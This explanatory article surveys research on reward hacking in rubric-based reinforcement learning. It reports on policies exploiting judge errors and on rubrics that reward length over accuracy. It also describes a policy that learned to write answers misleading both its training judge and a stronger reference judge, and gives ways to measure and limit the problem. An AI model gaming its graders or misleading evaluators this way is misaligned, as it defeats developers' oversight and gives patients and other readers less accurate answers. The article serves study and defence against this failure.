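Suppose a judge is right about 99 answers in 100, and its one mistake is to overrate an answer that cites invented sources. If each round of training multiplies the odds of such an answer by 1.1, these answers make up 54% of the policy's output after 50 rounds and over 99% after 100. The judge's accuracy on the policy's answers has fallen from 99% to under 1%, although the judge hasn't changed. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls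 or falls. This can happen without the policy planning to deceive anyone, because training strengthens whatever scored well.

### Counting false credit

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures this process in models that answer medical and science questions. The researchers, at the AI data company Scale AI, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. The policy wrote 16 answers to each question, and an LLM judge decided which criteria each answer met. If *w* is a criterion's weight, and *g* is 1 when the judge finds the criterion met and 0 when it doesn't, then

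*reward = [Σ w·g (positive weights) + Σ |w|·(1 − g) (negative weights)] / Σ |w|*

If a rubric gives weights of 5 and 3 to two merits and −2 to a fault, an answer that has only the first merit and avoids the fault scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. All the weights in the experiments were positive, so the reward was the share of the total weight that the judge credited.

The researchers trained the policy four times, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in each of two subjects. They kept everything else about training the same. A panel of three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but had no influence on training.

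Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the policy's answers to 300 test questions and picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. They counted a new credit as false only if all three panel members rejected it:

*exploitation rate = weight of false new credits / weight of all new credits*

If the judge newly credits 20 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 13 of them, the rate is 65%.

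| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Match with human experts, medicine | 76.3 | 80.2 |
| Match with human experts, science | 74.5 | 80.1 |
| Exploitation rate during training, medicine | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| Exploitation rate during training, science | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28% |

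With the weak judge, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's scores levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38, then fell to 0.36. On HealthBench, which has its own criteria and used a different grader, the same policy rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose by the same amount, about 25 percentage points, in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

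The rate can rise because the policy is making fewer real improvements, even if it isn't producing more false credits. If one period has 60 true and 40 false credits, the rate is 40%. If a later period has only 20 true credits and another 40 false ones, the rate is 67%. The researchers report that training also produced more false credits, so a drop in real improvement probably isn't the whole explanation. Either way, a high rate means that most of the policy's new credits are false.

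The two rows on human experts come from a separate check, in which medical and science experts decided whether answers met individual criteria. The figures are macro-F1 scores out of 100, which combine a judge's performance on passes and failures. The strong judge led the weak one by only about four points in medicine and six in science, yet the policies trained on their scores were very different. A developer who saw only the expert check might reasonably have chosen the weaker, cheaper judge.

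The strong judge also matched the experts about as well as the panel members did (their scores ranged from 79.4 to 81.3), so some of the credits the panel rejected in the strong judge's runs may have been correct. The evidence that a weak judge encourages exploitation is much better than the evidence that about a fifth of new credits are still false with a strong judge.

The researchers sorted 53,447 false credits from all four runs by type. In 36% of cases the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, in 35% it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the one required. These proportions barely changed during training or between the two judges, though the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes. A test before training can therefore show what kinds of mistake a judge makes, but not how often the policy will trigger them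 during training.

### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

A better judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves something out. On 500 questions, the panel compared the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge to those of the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't.

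The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Most of the trouble here seems to be specification error rather than application error. Criteria that ask for something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Criteria that require the answer to be correct or to avoid a fault carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and fault-avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. It's much harder to list every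 way an answer might mislead than to list facts a good answer should mention.

The longer answers contained more false claims, apparently because they contained more claims overall. Answers that met more of the criteria asking for content tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false did not rise (−0.01). A patient reading the longer answer would still encounter more errors. These are only correlations, and the researchers haven't yet trained a policy on rubrics that weight faults more heavily to see whether the decline disappears.

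A critic could say that nobody has shown the starting model's answers to be better, since the judges without rubrics are also language models and the human experts only checked verdicts on single criteria, never comparing whole answers. The judges without rubrics were also instructed to rate five qualities, including conciseness, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. Their preference for the shorter answers is therefore partly a result of their instructions.

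However, a bias peculiar to these models can't by itself explain the reversal, because the same three models gave both sets of verdicts. The verdicts differed because the models applied different criteria, and a reader who wants a thorough reference text might agree with the rubrics. The drop in factual correctness is harder to attribute to taste, and doctors could check it by counting false claims. They could also read pairs of answers in random order, without the rubrics, and say which they would rather a patient received. Until someone does that, the experiment shows that verdicts based on the rubrics and on a broader set of instructions diverge under training, and it gives fairly good but unconfirmed reason to think the rubrics are at fault.

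The size of the decline also depends on the questions. The trained model's overall rating without a rubric fell by 0.24 points on HealthBench's questions, compared with 1.02 on the original ones. The researchers connect the smaller effects to HealthBench's rubrics, which give more weight to avoiding faults. That can't explain the 0.24-point decline, because neither the model's training nor these ratings used HealthBench's rubrics.

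### Requirements that never reach the rubric

Developers increasingly have language models write the rubrics. A requirement can be missing from such a rubric because the program generated it and then discarded it. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, studied rubrics for due diligence, the checks that lawyers make on contracts and company records before a deal. One criterion might require the reviewer to notice that a report mentions seven retention awards but the accompanying schedule lists six.

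Their program searched each task's documents in five ways, for example by going through contract provisions or following a name from one document to another. On four tasks held back for testing, the resulting pool of candidate criteria covered 87.6% of the criteria that senior experts had written, but the program's 60 highest-ranked candidates covered only 34.9%. When the researchers chose 60 candidates using the experts' rubric, they could cover everything the pool covered. Developers don't have the experts' rubric in practice, but this result shows that the missing requirements were in the pool.

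The program ranked a candidate highly if it resembled others in the pool, so a requirement that appeared in five wordings could take several places on the list, while an important one that appeared once was left off. More searching in the same directions would not have fixed this.

Four tasks is a very small sample, and the model that wrote the criteria also decided which of them matched the experts'. Karkehabadi and colleagues also didn't train a policy on any of these rubrics. Still, a policy gets no reward for meeting a requirement that isn't on the list, so training doesn't encourage it to do so. A longer list of required facts wouldn't have helped with the medical rubrics, though, because their missing criteria were mostly penalties.

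### Changing the criteria at each step

A rubric that stays the same throughout training gives the policy a fixed target. If "well organised" appears in thousands of rubrics and the judge accepts any bulleted summary as proof, the policy can earn that credit on every question. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests removing some criteria at random each time the policy earns a reward. With ten criteria and a dropout rate of 30%, the reward might depend on seven of them at one step and a different seven later. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same seven, so that none can win by drawing easier criteria. The judge still marks all ten criteria in one call, so the method adds almost no computation.

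The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models' answers to benchmark questions outside the training data. In ordinary training on medical rubrics, the largest model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge rose to 72%. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for that model with and without dropout.

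| | Best score in training | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Medicine, no dropout | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about 30% dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| Medicine, about 50% dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, no dropout | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about 30% dropped | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| Science, about 50% dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout helped late in training, by as much as 7 points in science, but all the policies still declined after their peaks. In science the score fell 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the science run without dropout at its peak would have kept a score of 67.5%, ten points above the late average with dropout. But a developer needs regular scores from a better judge to find the peak, and in this case that judge cost 20 times as much per word. Dropout is most useful to someone who can't afford those scores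 or checks them too rarely.

A refinement called *block dropout* removes similar criteria together. Suppose a rubric states one requirement in three ways and the program drops half of all criteria. If it drops each independently, all three versions disappear at once only one time in eight, so the policy still gets some reward for the shortcut the other seven times. If it drops them as a block, they disappear half the time. Block dropout would suit the repetitive lists that similarity ranking tends to produce.

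Yang and colleagues show that dropout changes only the scale of the expected comparison between answers. It also adds noise, mostly to answers that owe their lead to a single criterion. They consider this a plausible but unproven explanation of the benefit. Dropout can't supply a criterion that the rubric never had. The stronger judge also scored answers against rubrics, so the gains don't show that people would find the answers better overall.

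### What a fixed test predicts

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built one such test, *RewardBench 2*, from 1,865 questions in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Most questions come with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers then compared reward models' scores on the test with how useful the models were in two jobs.

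In *best-of-N sampling*, a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. When 113 reward models each picked from 16 answers, their test scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. This task resembles the test because the model that writes the answers never changes.

The link between test scores and results was much weaker in training. The researchers used 17 of the reward models to train copies of the same policy. Very low test scores gave a rough warning of poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised the policy's average on nine tasks from 54.1 to about 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse results because they were built from a different version of the underlying language model than the policy was. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy on such a test is necessary but not sufficient for good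 training. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's model rather than simply download the reward model with the highest score.

A more accurate judge can train a worse policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares copies of a judge of creative writing saved at several points in its training. The copy that was right on 79.2% of a fixed test trained a better policy, according to a larger reference judge, than a later copy that was right on 82.3%.

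### Harmless and helpful errors

One reason accuracy predicts so little is that it counts every error equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out mathematically which errors matter in a simplified model of training, with one question and a fixed set of possible answers. When the answers have nothing in common, training pushes each one up or down at a rate of

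*push = probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)*

A scoring error is usually harmless if the answer's reward is still below the policy's average. Suppose the average is 0.55 and a poor answer gets 0.4 when it deserves 0.1. Training still makes that answer less probable, but more slowly.

Errors about very improbable answers also have little effect, because the push is proportional to the answer's probability. This qualifies the example of the invented sources, which assumed that the odds grow by the same factor in every round. An error that the policy almost never triggers may stay rare. But Shang and colleagues' guarantee covers only answers whose starting probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially as training goes on. It also concerns the policy's own answers, not those in a test set. In the medical experiment, the weak judge wrongly credited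 about 10% of all criteria on the starting model's answers, so there were many errors for training to reinforce.

An error in the reward can also help. Suppose the best answer deserves a reward of 1 and has a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer deserves 0.8 and has a probability of 10%, and everything else deserves −1. The average reward is about −0.82. The push on an answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is about 0.16 for the mediocre answer and 0.0018 for the best one. Correct rewards therefore strengthen the mediocre answer 89 times as fast as the best one, and the policy can settle on it for a very long time. A judge that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would steer the policy past it to the best one. By the same reasoning, giving a middling reward to a bad answer that the policy often writes can hold training up, even though that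 answer may never outscore the best one.

Rubrics are open to this problem because they give partial credit. In one experiment, Shang and colleagues trained a small model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start of training, rewarding each separately could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding the model only when it followed both could lead it to learn both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both methods tended to work. A developer therefore needs to know what the model can already do before choosing between them.

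These results suggest a fairer way to score reward models. For pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, *harm-aware accuracy* is the share of pairs that satisfy

*reward of worse answer < the larger of (reward of better answer, policy's average reward)*

Suppose the average is again 0.55. If a reward model gives the better answer 0.2 and the worse one 0.5, this is a mistake under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training discourages both answers. If it gives them 0.6 and 0.9, this is a mistake under both measures. Harm-aware accuracy can miss a mistake when the better answer is the best the policy can write, since training then discourages the answer it should encourage.

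The researchers trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and used a separate reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it is not a reliable way to choose a reward model. The harm an error does depends on the policy being trained, so a reward model has no single accuracy that matters for training.

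### Policies that mislead the reference judge

Most of these experiments rely on a stronger judge to reveal what the training judge misses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a policy can also mislead the stronger judge, which served as their reference. They compared training judges that reason before giving a score with judges that give a score directly. On a fixed test, a direct judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with the reference judge slightly more than a reasoning judge with 4 billion (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet policies trained with direct judges of any size ended in severe reward hacking, while those trained with reasoning judges earned higher and higher scores from the reference judge.

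When the researchers read the answers, they found that the highest-scoring policy had learned to write in a way that misled judges about how good its answers were. It also did well on a public benchmark with a different model as judge, and changing the reference judge's instructions to guard against the problem didn't work. High scores from several judges, like agreement between panels, can therefore reflect a shared mistake.

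Raychev and colleagues reached a different ranking. Their reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test at every size, but judges that gave only a verdict trained the higher-rated policy in seven of eight comparisons. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues used a reference judge that reasons, and their successful training judges had been trained on its reasoning. Reasoning judges without that training also led to reward hacking. In Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing study, the reference judge gives only verdicts, like the training judges that did best. In both studies, then, the reference judge gave higher ratings to policies whose training judge worked as it did, so some of the advantage may come from that similarity rather than from better quality.

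Raychev and colleagues mention a possibility like this but didn't test it. They asked another model to compare the best policies from two of the settings, and it preferred those from the verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to support either side. They also rewarded their reasoning judges only for correct verdicts, not for sound reasons as in the Rationale Consistency experiments, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning itself does harm.

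### What to measure during training

A developer should at least have a stronger judge, preferably from another company, regularly score the policy on questions outside the training set. The useful signal is one judge's score falling while the other's rises. A training judge that is more generous by a constant amount would cause a gap between the scores from the start, but not this divergence.

For developers who can't afford a panel, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a measure that needs no other judge, the *self-internalization gap*. The policy writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in view. A program then calculates how probable the same policy finds each of those answers with the rubric and without it:

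*gap = average of [log P(answer, without rubric) − log P(answer, with rubric)]*

The average is per token (a word or part of a word) so that long answers don't dominate. The gap starts below zero and rises towards zero as the policy learns to write unaided what it would write with the rubric in view. In the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them. The training judge's scores peaked at or near the end of every run, so they didn't show when to stop. But the gap measures progress towards answers that follow the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric is incomplete.

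| Measure | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the training judge and a stronger judge | One rises while the other falls | Answers that mislead both |
| Exploitation rate | It climbs from one check to the next | Faults that no criterion mentions |
| Self-internalization gap | It stops closing | Faults that no criterion mentions |
| Length, false claims and repeated phrasing | Any of them rises sharply | Faults that leave all three unchanged |
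| Blind comparison with the starting model by people | They prefer the starting model | Small differences, and errors the readers can't spot |

A good score can hide repeated phrasing, because a judge that reads two stories at a time cannot detect repetition across the whole set. In one of the creative-writing runs, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated point began with the same line.

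The comparison by people is the most expensive measure and the hardest to replace. The readers should see the answers in random order and without the rubric, and some of them should know the subject well enough to catch false claims. A hundred comparisons would be more than enough to detect a preference as strong as the panel's 78%, but too few to detect one of 52%. Evaluators can use the same answers to estimate application and specification error again, since the estimates from before training are based on answers that the policy may no longer write.

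The developer should save copies of the policy throughout training and decide in advance what result will stop the run. If the stronger judge's scores determine which copy to keep, they will probably overstate that copy's quality, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Testing the chosen copy on new questions, with an evaluator that played no part in the choice, will give a fairer estimate.
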